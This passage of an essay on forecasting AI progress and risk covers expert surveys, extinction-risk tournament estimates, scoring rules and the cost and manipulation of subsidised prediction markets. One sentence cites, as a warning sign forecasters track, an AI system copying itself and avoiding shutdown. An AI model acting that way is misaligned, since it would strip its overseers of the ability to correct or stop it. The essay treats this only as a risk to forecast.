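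Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of the answers were usable. The organisers think the sample has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. That would make the survey's forecast dates later than those of the people building the systems. Sarma and colleagues worry that such surveys are biased in the opposite direction, because people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

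Forecasting platforms need questions they can settle, so they replace the general idea of AGI with a list of checkable criteria. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes crowd forecasts too early, because the criteria are easier to meet than the general idea. But lenient criteria can't explain a shift as large as the one on Metaculus, where users moved their date from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026.

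Some researchers try to avoid opinion by calculating a date, but they still rely on it when choosing the inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimates how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when developers will be able to afford it. Her median was around 2050, but later versions with updated trends give about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the assumptions can shift the result by decades.

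Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions and found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. This gives some truth to the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait was 45 years in 2016, but it had shrunk to 24 years by 2023 and 18 by 2024, both within the 15-to-25-year range.

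### What can be forecast so far

In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues rate the signals people use to predict AI. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, to capital investment and to the general movement in forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the assumption that models will keep improving with more computing power and data, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it has been.

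The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous. Surveys, platforms and formal models have all moved in the same direction, but in response to the same new AI systems. The review itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

The computing power used to train the leading models is easier to forecast. It has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so anyone who extended the trend would have done well. But the range is still wide, since three years of growth at those rates would multiply it by anywhere from 64 to 216. Forecasts of computing power also don't show what the resulting models will be able to do. The most encouraging evidence that capabilities can be forecast comes from the benchmark forecasts for 2025, although they cover only one year and five tests.

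Forecasts of AI's effects on society start from much poorer data. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work this badly, they are unlikely to judge its effect on the whole economy any better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. To score that forecast, someone will have to measure AI-assisted working hours consistently until then. A statistics office could do this, and the data might improve future forecasts more than recruiting another hundred forecasters would.

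The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. One result won't be enough to tell which group is better at long-range forecasting, and most forecast dates for AGI are later still. Governments could build a track record sooner by paying for forecasts of intermediate milestones, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. If the questions had deadlines one, two and three years away, governments could begin to see by 2029 how quickly accuracy declines over longer periods.

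## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be forecast?

A forecast that AI has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 is far harder to check than a forecast of a benchmark score, which anyone can check once the year is over. If no such catastrophe happens, 2% and 0.02% will both look reasonable. Governments still have some reason to ask for these estimates, because the worst outcomes are a large part of the case for strict rules on AI.

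### Bets that nobody can collect

A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to a trader who is sure it will, because she would not be alive to collect. Its price should therefore stay near zero however likely traders think extinction is.

Prices can also mislead when a disaster leaves survivors. Suppose a trader sees a 5% chance that AI will cause a collapse in which a dollar buys only what 20 cents buys today. To her, the "yes" side of a $1 contract is worth 0.05 × 20 cents, or 1 cent, and the "no" side is worth 95 cents. She would be indifferent between the two at a "yes" price of about 1 cent, so an official who read the price as a probability would underestimate hers by a factor of five. The price can also be too high. If the disaster would ruin her but leave the financial system working, an extra dollar might be worth three times as much to her then as now, which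 would raise the price to almost 14 cents. Nobody can convert the price back into a probability without knowing how much traders expect a dollar to be worth to them after the disaster.

*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a post that favours using markets to keep the public informed about AI laboratories, raises this problem but does not solve it.

### Scores that hardly differ

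Platforms and panels don't have to pay out on a disaster, but they still have to score the forecasts, and Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.001² = 0.000001 and 0.01² = 0.0001, a difference of about 0.0001. A forecaster who says 71% instead of 70% for an election result that then occurs improves her score by about 0.006, or about sixty times as much. Even if the disaster happens, the two forecasters' scores are close, at 0.998 and 0.980.

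Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score instead. This is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the best possible score is zero. If the disaster happens, the two forecasters score −6.9 and −4.6, and anyone who called it impossible scores minus infinity. If it doesn't happen, they score −0.001 and −0.010. The gap between these last two scores is nearly as large as the one between 70% and 71% on an ordinary question, so the logarithmic score is an improvement, but a single question still provides very little information.

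More questions would help if there were enough of them, but nobody can write 300 independent questions about the end of the world. If events each have a 1% chance, it takes about that many independent ones before it becomes surprising that none has happened. The chance of that outcome is then about 5%.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often similar things have happened, but no AI system has ever killed a large share of humanity. Without a base rate, estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that members of the public put the probability of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team,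 but that it had probably affected experts and superforecasters less. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a similar difficulty with tiny probabilities, which people usually treat as zero but exaggerate when asked to think about them.

### What the 2022 tournament found

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, also forecast the risk of disasters as far ahead as 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, calls them the first public forecasts of AI extinction risk by superforecasters with an incentive to be accurate. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI.

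| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while experts across all the tournament's subjects gave 20% and 6%.

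The experts may not be typical of their fields. Readers of the announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so the answers probably reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of AI.

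### Why nobody changed their mind

Participants worked in teams and could win money for explanations that persuaded others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had substantially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies from mostly anonymous teammates often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

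The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, this time with video calls as well as written discussion. It reports that the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours and the concerned experts 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

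The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them. They also agreed on much of the technology, and both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. In effect, each group had chosen a different base rate, and no evidence available in 2023 could show which was right.

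Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population.

The 20% figure is not a typical expert view. The institute recruited people because they disagreed, and it found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

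### Scoring people on other people's answers

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser randomly splits good forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Both teams can be scored within days. If the teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to look honestly for the truth, each can best predict the other's forecast by working out the right answer. The method fails if the teams collude or settle for the same lazy guess.

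Reciprocal scoring has worked on questions with known answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to be scored on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The people with the best scores were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. These results are limited evidence that the best forecasters think the risk is very low. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, but only about as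 good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity.

Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for sharing a mistake. The superforecasters' 9.3% forecast for the MATH benchmark was badly wrong, but anyone who had predicted that figure exactly would have got a perfect score. The method may make people work harder on distant questions, but it can't settle which of two groups is right.

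### Looking for earlier signs

Forecasters build a conditional tree by starting with a distant event and working back to signs they could observe sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give an example with invented numbers. Its three questions are whether AI will reach a certain score on a programming test by 2030, whether world economic growth will pass 15% a year by 2045, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. If AI reaches the score, rapid growth has a 45% chance, and catastrophe has a 20% chance with rapid growth and an 8% chance without it. The total chance of catastrophe is then (0.45 × 20%) + (0.55 × 8%), or 13.4%. If AI misses the score, rapid growth has a 10% chance, and catastrophe has a 5% chance with rapid growth and a 1% chance without it, for a total of 1.4%. Someone who believed these numbers would therefore learn a lot about the risk of catastrophe from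 the result of the programming test.

One way to measure a question's usefulness is to take the gap between the average forecasts of catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no, then divide it by how much forecasters disagree in each case. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, because the answer shouldn't change anyone's view of AI. This ratio ignores how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that forecasters would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it.

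The real signs found so far are much less informative than the invented ones. One of the best that the 22 participants found in 2023 was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. On average, learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the concerned group from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which are close to the first two questions in the invented tree, mattered less to both groups.

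In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts build such trees for AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Metaculus now invites the public to forecast whether the four most informative signs will appear, and to estimate the chance of extinction with and without each one. Once it is known whether a sign has appeared, forecasters will have to revise their estimates as they said they would or explain why they haven't. This advance commitment seems useful even if the two sides still disagree widely.

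### Disasters small enough to observe

Questions about smaller disasters are easier to settle and may be more useful to a health or security department. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies then added safeguards to the models and screened orders for synthetic DNA.

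Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If their conditional forecast was right, the chance of such an epidemic within ten years rose from about 3% to 14% without further safeguards. It will be hard to find out whether the forecast was right, because five years without an epidemic would be likely either way, with a 93% chance at the higher risk and a 98.5% chance at the lower one.

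Forecasters could also extrapolate from small incidents to large ones, but the result depends heavily on how much rarer deadlier incidents are assumed to be. Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 100 people start happening once a decade. If incidents become a tenth as common with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of one that kills 800 million people within 75 years is about one in a million. If they become a third as common, it is about 1 in 260. A handful of incidents would not be enough to tell these patterns apart. An AI system that turned against people also might not cause any small incidents first.

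### Building an estimate from parts

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for one, because they know how often a reactor's components fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this method to a 1975 US study of reactor safety and consider how to adapt it to AI. Their work draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

For cyberattacks, a panel could estimate the number of attempts a year, the share that succeed, and the share of successes that cause major damage, then multiply the three to get the expected number of major attacks. With invented figures of 200, 10% and 5%, the result is one a year. If AI doubled all three, the result would be eight. Errors also multiply, so experts who estimate each input at double its true value will overstate the risk eightfold.

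The advantage of such a model is that people can test some of its parts. For example, an evaluation might show that an AI system makes attackers much better at breaking into networks, and a Bayesian network, which sets out how the probability of each event depends on others, would show how far that result should change the estimate of major attacks. But nobody has a list of most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as engineers do for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues also note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated inputs from experts. One adaptation they describe seems more honest because it gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and records the assumptions behind them.

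Regulators have started asking for risk models, but there is no agreed way to build them. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it.

### Interest rates and insurance

People can bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he gives a worried friend $100 today, and she promises to repay him in ten years if the world still exists. At 4% annual interest, he would want $148. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the world will end first, she should be willing to promise up to $164, an annual interest rate of 5.1%. But an outsider could not tell from that rate whether she feared extinction or had poor credit.

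Interest rates in the wider economy should contain a similar signal, because people who think the world may end soon have less reason to save. At most of the probabilities discussed here, the signal would be too weak to detect. If the risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction would add about 0.04 percentage points to interest rates, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add 0.005. Bond yields can move by more than either amount in a day. The concerned group's 20% would add nearly 0.3 points, which might be noticeable. But interest rates also rise when people expect to be much richer, so the increase could reflect optimism about AI instead of fear of it.

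Insurance premiums are a more promising source of forecasts for limited harms, such as a costly AI-assisted cyberattack, because the insurer should still be able to pay claims. The premium would overstate the expected loss because it also covers the insurer's costs and profit. For a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer, the premium could understate the expected loss, because the insurer can't lose more than it owns.

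### Are the numbers worth having?

The objection to these estimates is that nobody can check them, yet they look like forecasts that can be checked. For example, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suppose that biological threats have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, that ordinary expert advice would reduce this to 8%, and that their own methods would reduce it to 5.7%. Applied to a billion lives, the difference between 8% and 5.7% comes to 23 million expected lives saved. They admit that the effect sizes are guesswork, but someone writing a ministerial briefing could easily quote the 23 million and leave out the warning.

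The usual answer is that governments rely on probabilities whether or not they write them down. Tetlock argued about this in 2013 with Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*. They began a joint paper but never finished it, partly because Tetlock didn't accept that making institutions robust to shocks could replace estimating probabilities. Protecting against extreme disasters is very expensive, so somebody has to set priorities, which requires judging which disasters are more likely.

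There is some evidence that precise numbers are useful for rare events. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, whose research found that forecasters gained most from precision when probabilities were very small. But his example compared 5% with 2%, and forecasters may not be able to tell 0.38% from 0.088%.

Some scholars would penalise forecasters more for underestimating extinction risk than for overestimating it, because the consequences are worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this, and they seem right. Officials can decide to be cautious once they have an honest estimate, but they can't easily correct one that forecasters have inflated.

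The exact probability may not matter for some decisions. The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. However, when superforecasters divided $50 billion from scratch after the tournament, they put nuclear risk first. The probability would matter for a proposal to halt AI development, because a 3% chance of extinction might justify a halt when a 0.4% chance would not. Governments currently have no way to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

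## How would a subsidised market on AI work, and what would it cost?

In a subsidised market, a sponsor agrees in advance to lose a limited sum to traders who make the price more accurate. The sponsor usually does this through an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. A government could run a small market for at most $693 a question, plus staff and software. A subsidy that small would give experts little reason to do serious research, and almost no reason to correct the price on a question about a rare disaster.

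### Why thin markets fail

Suppose an engineer has good reason to think that an AI system will pass a certain hacking test by December, and nobody else has studied the question. On an ordinary exchange, she needs somebody to bet against her. If she posts an offer, whoever eventually accepts it may have newer information than she does. The offer also reveals her view to everyone, as Chen and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, and she will probably get nothing in return. So she stays away, as does the next expert, who finds an empty market.

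Adding more experts to a market doesn't necessarily help. One trader's profit is another's loss, so a careful trader who receives an offer from an expert should wonder what the expert knows. Economists have proved that, under idealised assumptions, rational people who want only profit will not trade with one another. A working market therefore needs people who trade for some other reason. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) lists entertainment, overconfidence and the wish to insure against a loss. The betting exchange Tradesports attracted plenty of such people to contracts on the presidential election and the fate of Martha Stewart, but not to a contract on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005. Most questions that a regulator would ask about AI would probably not attract many either.

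A sponsor willing to lose money can take the place of these other traders. The engineer can then trade with the sponsor's program at any hour, even if nobody else visits the market, and on average she profits if she knows more than the current price reflects.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The program needs a formula for its prices, and the sponsor needs to know the largest possible loss. Robin Hanson devised a rule that provides both. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes it as a scoring rule that people share. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own if they pay off the previous forecaster according to that person's score. The sponsor pays only the last forecaster.

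In practice, people buy and sell shares. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If traders hold *q*₁ "yes" shares and *q*₂ "no" shares, the program calculates

C = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. A trader who changes the number of shares pays the difference between the new value of C and the old one. The price of "yes" is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more "yes" shares, which works out as

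*p* = e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)).

With no shares sold, the price is 50 cents. With a larger *b*, it takes more money to move the price.

Suppose *b* = $1,000 and the engineer thinks the system has a 70% chance of passing the test. For the price to reach 70 cents, e^(*q*₁/*b*) must equal 0.7/0.3, so she has to buy 1,000 × ln(7/3), or 847, "yes" shares. C rises from 1,000 × ln 2, or $693, to $1,204, so she pays $511. If the system passes, her shares pay $847 and she makes $336. If it fails, she loses the $511. If the true chance is 70%, her average profit is 0.7 × $336 − 0.3 × $511, or about $82.

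Her $336 also equals *b* times the improvement in the logarithmic score. The old forecast of 50% scores ln 0.5 = −0.693 and hers of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.357, a difference of 0.336.

The sponsor's loss has a limit. Suppose the event happens. The sponsor owes $1 on each of the *q*₁ "yes" shares and has collected the final value of C minus the starting $693. But C is always larger than *q*₁, because *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*)) equals *q*₁ and the formula for C adds another positive term inside the logarithm. The sponsor therefore loses less than $693, however many people trade. The same reasoning applies if the event doesn't happen. In general, the limit is *b* ln 2 for a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, and *b* ln *n* for a question with *n* possible answers that start out equally likely. With the same *b*, the sponsor of a market on which of ten companies will have the best model could lose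 up to $2,303.

The sponsor's loss does not depend on the number of trades. If a second trader moves the price from 70% to 90% and the event happens, she makes $251, and the sponsor has lost $588 in all. A single trader who moved it from 50% to 90% would have made $588. This also protects the sponsor against people who trade only to collect the subsidy, because buying shares and selling them straight back earns nothing. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that traders could easily abuse a subsidy paid per trade.

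### What a hundred questions would cost

At *b* = $1,000, a hundred yes-or-no questions would cost the sponsor at most $69,300. If every price ended at 70% or 30% and those prices were well calibrated, the expected total would be about $8,200. A sponsor should still budget for nearly the maximum, because most markets stay open until people know the answer. Suppose the price is 70% when a laboratory announces that its system has passed the test. The first trader to see the announcement can push the price to 99% and make $347, more than the engineer made for research that may have taken her weeks. Closing the market before the expected announcement would save that money, but laboratories rarely publish results on a fixed date.

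The larger problem is that $82 is poor pay for research. A specialist who charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to study a question would want about $2,000, which requires *b* to be about $24,300. The maximum loss then rises to $16,850 a question, or $1.7 million for a hundred questions. These figures assume her research shows that the price is wrong by 20 percentage points. If it only moves the price from 50% to 55%, she can expect about $122. The reward shrinks much faster than the correction, so this kind of market gives traders little reason to correct small errors.

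Hanson (2007) proves in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that, for a given *b*, covering every combination of answers costs the sponsor no more than covering the basic questions separately. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a single market maker covering them all could lose at most *b* ln 1,024, or $6,931, which is ten times the limit for one question. Traders could then bet on whether AI systems will cause a major cyberattack if they pass the hacking test, at no extra cost to the sponsor. Hanson also shows that under his rule such a bet does not change the price of passing the test, and that no other rule of this type has this property when there are three or more outcomes.

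A combinatorial market maker is difficult to compute because a hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. It is also unclear how well people would use these combinations. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida tested this type of market maker in the laboratory with as few as three people and three variables (*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, 2009), but their subjects didn't have to find their own information, whereas AI specialists would.

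### Why rare events get so little attention

The subsidy shrinks rapidly when the price is close to zero. The table shows what a trader can earn at *b* = $1,000 by halving a price that is twice as high as it should be. She must risk $693 in every case.

| Correction | Profit if the event doesn't happen | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | $405 | $131 |
| 20% to 10% | $118 | $37 |
| 10% to 5% | $54 | $17 |
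| 1% to 0.5% | $5 | $1.55 |

Traders won't study the chance of an AI disaster for the average profit of $1.55 on the last line. To raise that profit to the engineer's $82, the sponsor would need *b* to be about $53,000. *LOPMM* (2026), a study of market makers for combined bets, gives the sponsor's loss as *b* times the logarithm of the final price divided by the opening price. If the market opened at 1% and the disaster happened, this sponsor could lose 53,000 × ln 100, or nearly $245,000. A sponsor who believes the opening 1% should expect an average loss of no more than about $3,000, but a finance ministry may not want to explain why it owes traders $245,000 after a disaster.

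Opening the market at 50% instead would waste money. At *b* = $1,000, the first trader could push the price down to 1% and almost certainly make $683 just for knowing that disasters are unlikely. Hanson advises sponsors to open the market at their own best estimate so that they pay only for new information.

A different pricing rule could shift more of the subsidy towards rare events. Chen and Pennock compare the logarithmic rule with one based on a different model of how cautious the market maker is. For the same maximum loss, the second rule makes the price harder to move near 0% and 100% but easier to move near 50%. They prove that no rule can do better than another at every price. A sponsor interested mainly in disasters could sensibly choose the second rule, although prices on its ordinary questions would then be easier to move.

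Fees make the problem worse. Wolfers and Zitzewitz imagine an event with a true chance of 3% and a market maker who buys contracts at 2 cents and sells them at 4 to cover costs. If traders also pay a fee of a cent per contract, they will buy only if they put the chance above 5% and sell only if they put it below 1%, so people with moderate, accurate opinions don't trade. A public sponsor could afford to charge no fees, and probably should do so for rare events.

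### Why distant deadlines distort prices

Money in a long-running market could be earning interest elsewhere. Suppose an event five years away has a true chance of 1%, but its price is 15 cents. Somebody who knows this can buy "no" for 85 cents and will almost certainly receive $1 after five years. But at 4% interest, 85 cents in safe government bonds would grow to $1.03 over the same period, so she is better off with the bonds.

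She gains by betting against the event only if the "no" share costs less than the present value of its average payout (99 cents ÷ 1.04⁵, or 81.4 cents). The price of "yes" can therefore rise to nearly 19 cents, implying a probability of nearly 19%, before anyone has a reason to correct it. Nobody should pay more than 0.8 cents for "yes", so any price between 0.8 and about 19 cents can persist. The range is wider for later deadlines.

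| Time until the answer | Prices that can persist if the true chance is 1% | Prices that can persist if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% to 5% | 48% to 52% |
| 5 years | 0.8% to 19% | 41% to 59% |
| 10 years | 0.7% to 33% | 34% to 66% |

For a question about 2100, the market price could be almost anything up to 95% even if the true chance were 1%. An automated market maker doesn't fix this. If the government opened a five-year market at 10% and the true chance was 1%, sensible traders would leave the price alone, so the market's forecast would just be the government's own opening guess.

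The operator can fix this by paying interest on stakes. Each pair of "yes" and "no" shares represents a dollar that somebody has deposited, so the operator can invest it in government bonds and pay the winner the proceeds. After five years at 4%, a winning share would pay about $1.22 instead of $1. The buyer of "no" then earns the same interest as she would from bonds, and she gains whenever "yes" costs more than 1 cent. This costs the sponsor little because the interest comes from the deposits.

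Even with interest, few people will tie up $693 for years to make $5 on a rare event. A government would do better to put most of the subsidy into questions that resolve within a year or two and leave longer-term questions to a panel.

### Real money, play money and prizes

Play money costs nothing to give away, so the sponsor can subsidise the market maker as heavily as it likes. It also avoids many of the legal problems of betting. The evidence on the accuracy of play-money prices is favourable, which might surprise economists, since nobody loses anything by being wrong.

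In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared prices for American football games on Tradesports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the two often gave different predictions but were about equally well calibrated. This is good evidence for sport, which fans study without being paid, but weaker evidence for subjects that few people follow out of interest, such as the number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals.

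Manifold is a closer comparison because many of its users care about AI. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Manifold's play-money markets are generally well calibrated and that, in one comparison, they beat more traditional markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. Manifold's Brier scores are slightly worse than those of Metaculus, which has no trading.

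Manifold's currency always had some monetary value, though, because users could convert 100 units into a $1 donation to charity. In April 2024 the company announced that it would cut this rate by 90% and gave users a short period to donate at the old rate. In the week after the announcement, the value of donations to the most popular charity rose more than 200-fold. Users evidently cared about the money, even though they could not keep it. Reputation mattered too, and one successful trader called doing well on the site a badge of honour.

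A funder could also pay people to take part. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, the market on foreign events that IARPA funded before SciCast. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 300 users a month and about a hundred questions open at a time. It paid users $3,000 a month, apparently in total, which would be about $10 each, and paid nothing for accuracy. Flat pay can keep people coming back, but it doesn't encourage them to work harder on difficult questions.

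Prizes for the top of a leaderboard reward gambling as well as accuracy. A trader in fortieth place gains nothing by finishing thirtieth, so she may bet everything on an unlikely event that would take her to first. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this "doubling up". A sponsor could instead award lottery tickets, which Hanson mentions as a way to pay people who dislike risk. If every point a trader earns adds the same small amount to her chance of a prize, she has no reason to take wild bets.

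Play money with a raffle of this kind looks like the best starting point for a government. Real money becomes more attractive when a question requires costly research, because a specialist who needs $2,000 to cover her time won't work for points. But a government could also pay her to sit on a panel, which wouldn't require her to risk her own savings.

### How cheaply can somebody move the price?

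An AI company might want an accident to look unlikely while a parliament debates a safety law. Suppose the market price is an accurate 20% and *b* is $1,000. If the company pushes the price down to 10%, it loses $693 if there is an accident and makes $118 if there isn't. Its average loss is $44, which is very little for halving a published estimate of risk.

The defence against this is that an informed trader can profit from the company's loss. She can expect to make the same $44 by moving the price back to 20%, and another $44 if the company pushes it down again. Manipulation therefore works like an extra subsidy, provided somebody is watching the market and knows that 20% was right. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite theoretical work by Hanson and Ryan Oprea in support of this, and add that letting anyone trade makes manipulation more expensive.

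In large or well-known markets, the defence has usually worked. On 16 October 2004, heavy selling on Tradesports pushed the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 53 cents to 10. Other traders reversed the fall within 24 hours. The economist Koleman Strumpf placed random $500 bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which also had only a temporary effect. Colin Camerer placed bets on horses at a racetrack and then cancelled them, and the odds recovered within about 20 minutes.

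More worryingly, Rasooly and Rozzi found that bets they placed to move prices on Manifold still had a visible effect after 60 days. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They raised prices by five percentage points in one group, lowered them by five points in another, and left the third alone. Other traders pushed the prices part of the way back, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly. A smaller experiment, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

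These were very thin markets. When the researchers placed their bets, an average of 27 people had traded in each, and the average volume was 1,879 units of play money, or about $19. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move. A government market on a specialised AI question might well have only 27 traders, so this experiment is the more relevant evidence, though it doesn't show that somebody could distort a presidential election market for long. Prices were harder to move where there were more traders or more comments, and where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question.

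The likely explanation is that people learn from the price. Someone who sees it rise from 50% to 55% may assume that another trader knows something, and leave the price there. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders. When the traders had widely spread opinions and ignored the price, the market undid about 40% of the manipulation. When they simply adopted the price as their own opinion, it undid none. Traders are also more likely to believe a small price change than a large one, which may be why the attempt to move the price of the Bush contract from 53 cents to 10 failed so quickly.

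Laboratory experiments have studied manipulation since at least 2006, but they are less useful here. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the traders are typically undergraduates forecasting something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that researchers can rarely afford more than a handful of markets. A student who knows that the experimenter has given her half the answer also has good reason to trust that information over the market price, whereas an outsider guessing about an unreleased AI model does not have good reason to trust her guess over it.

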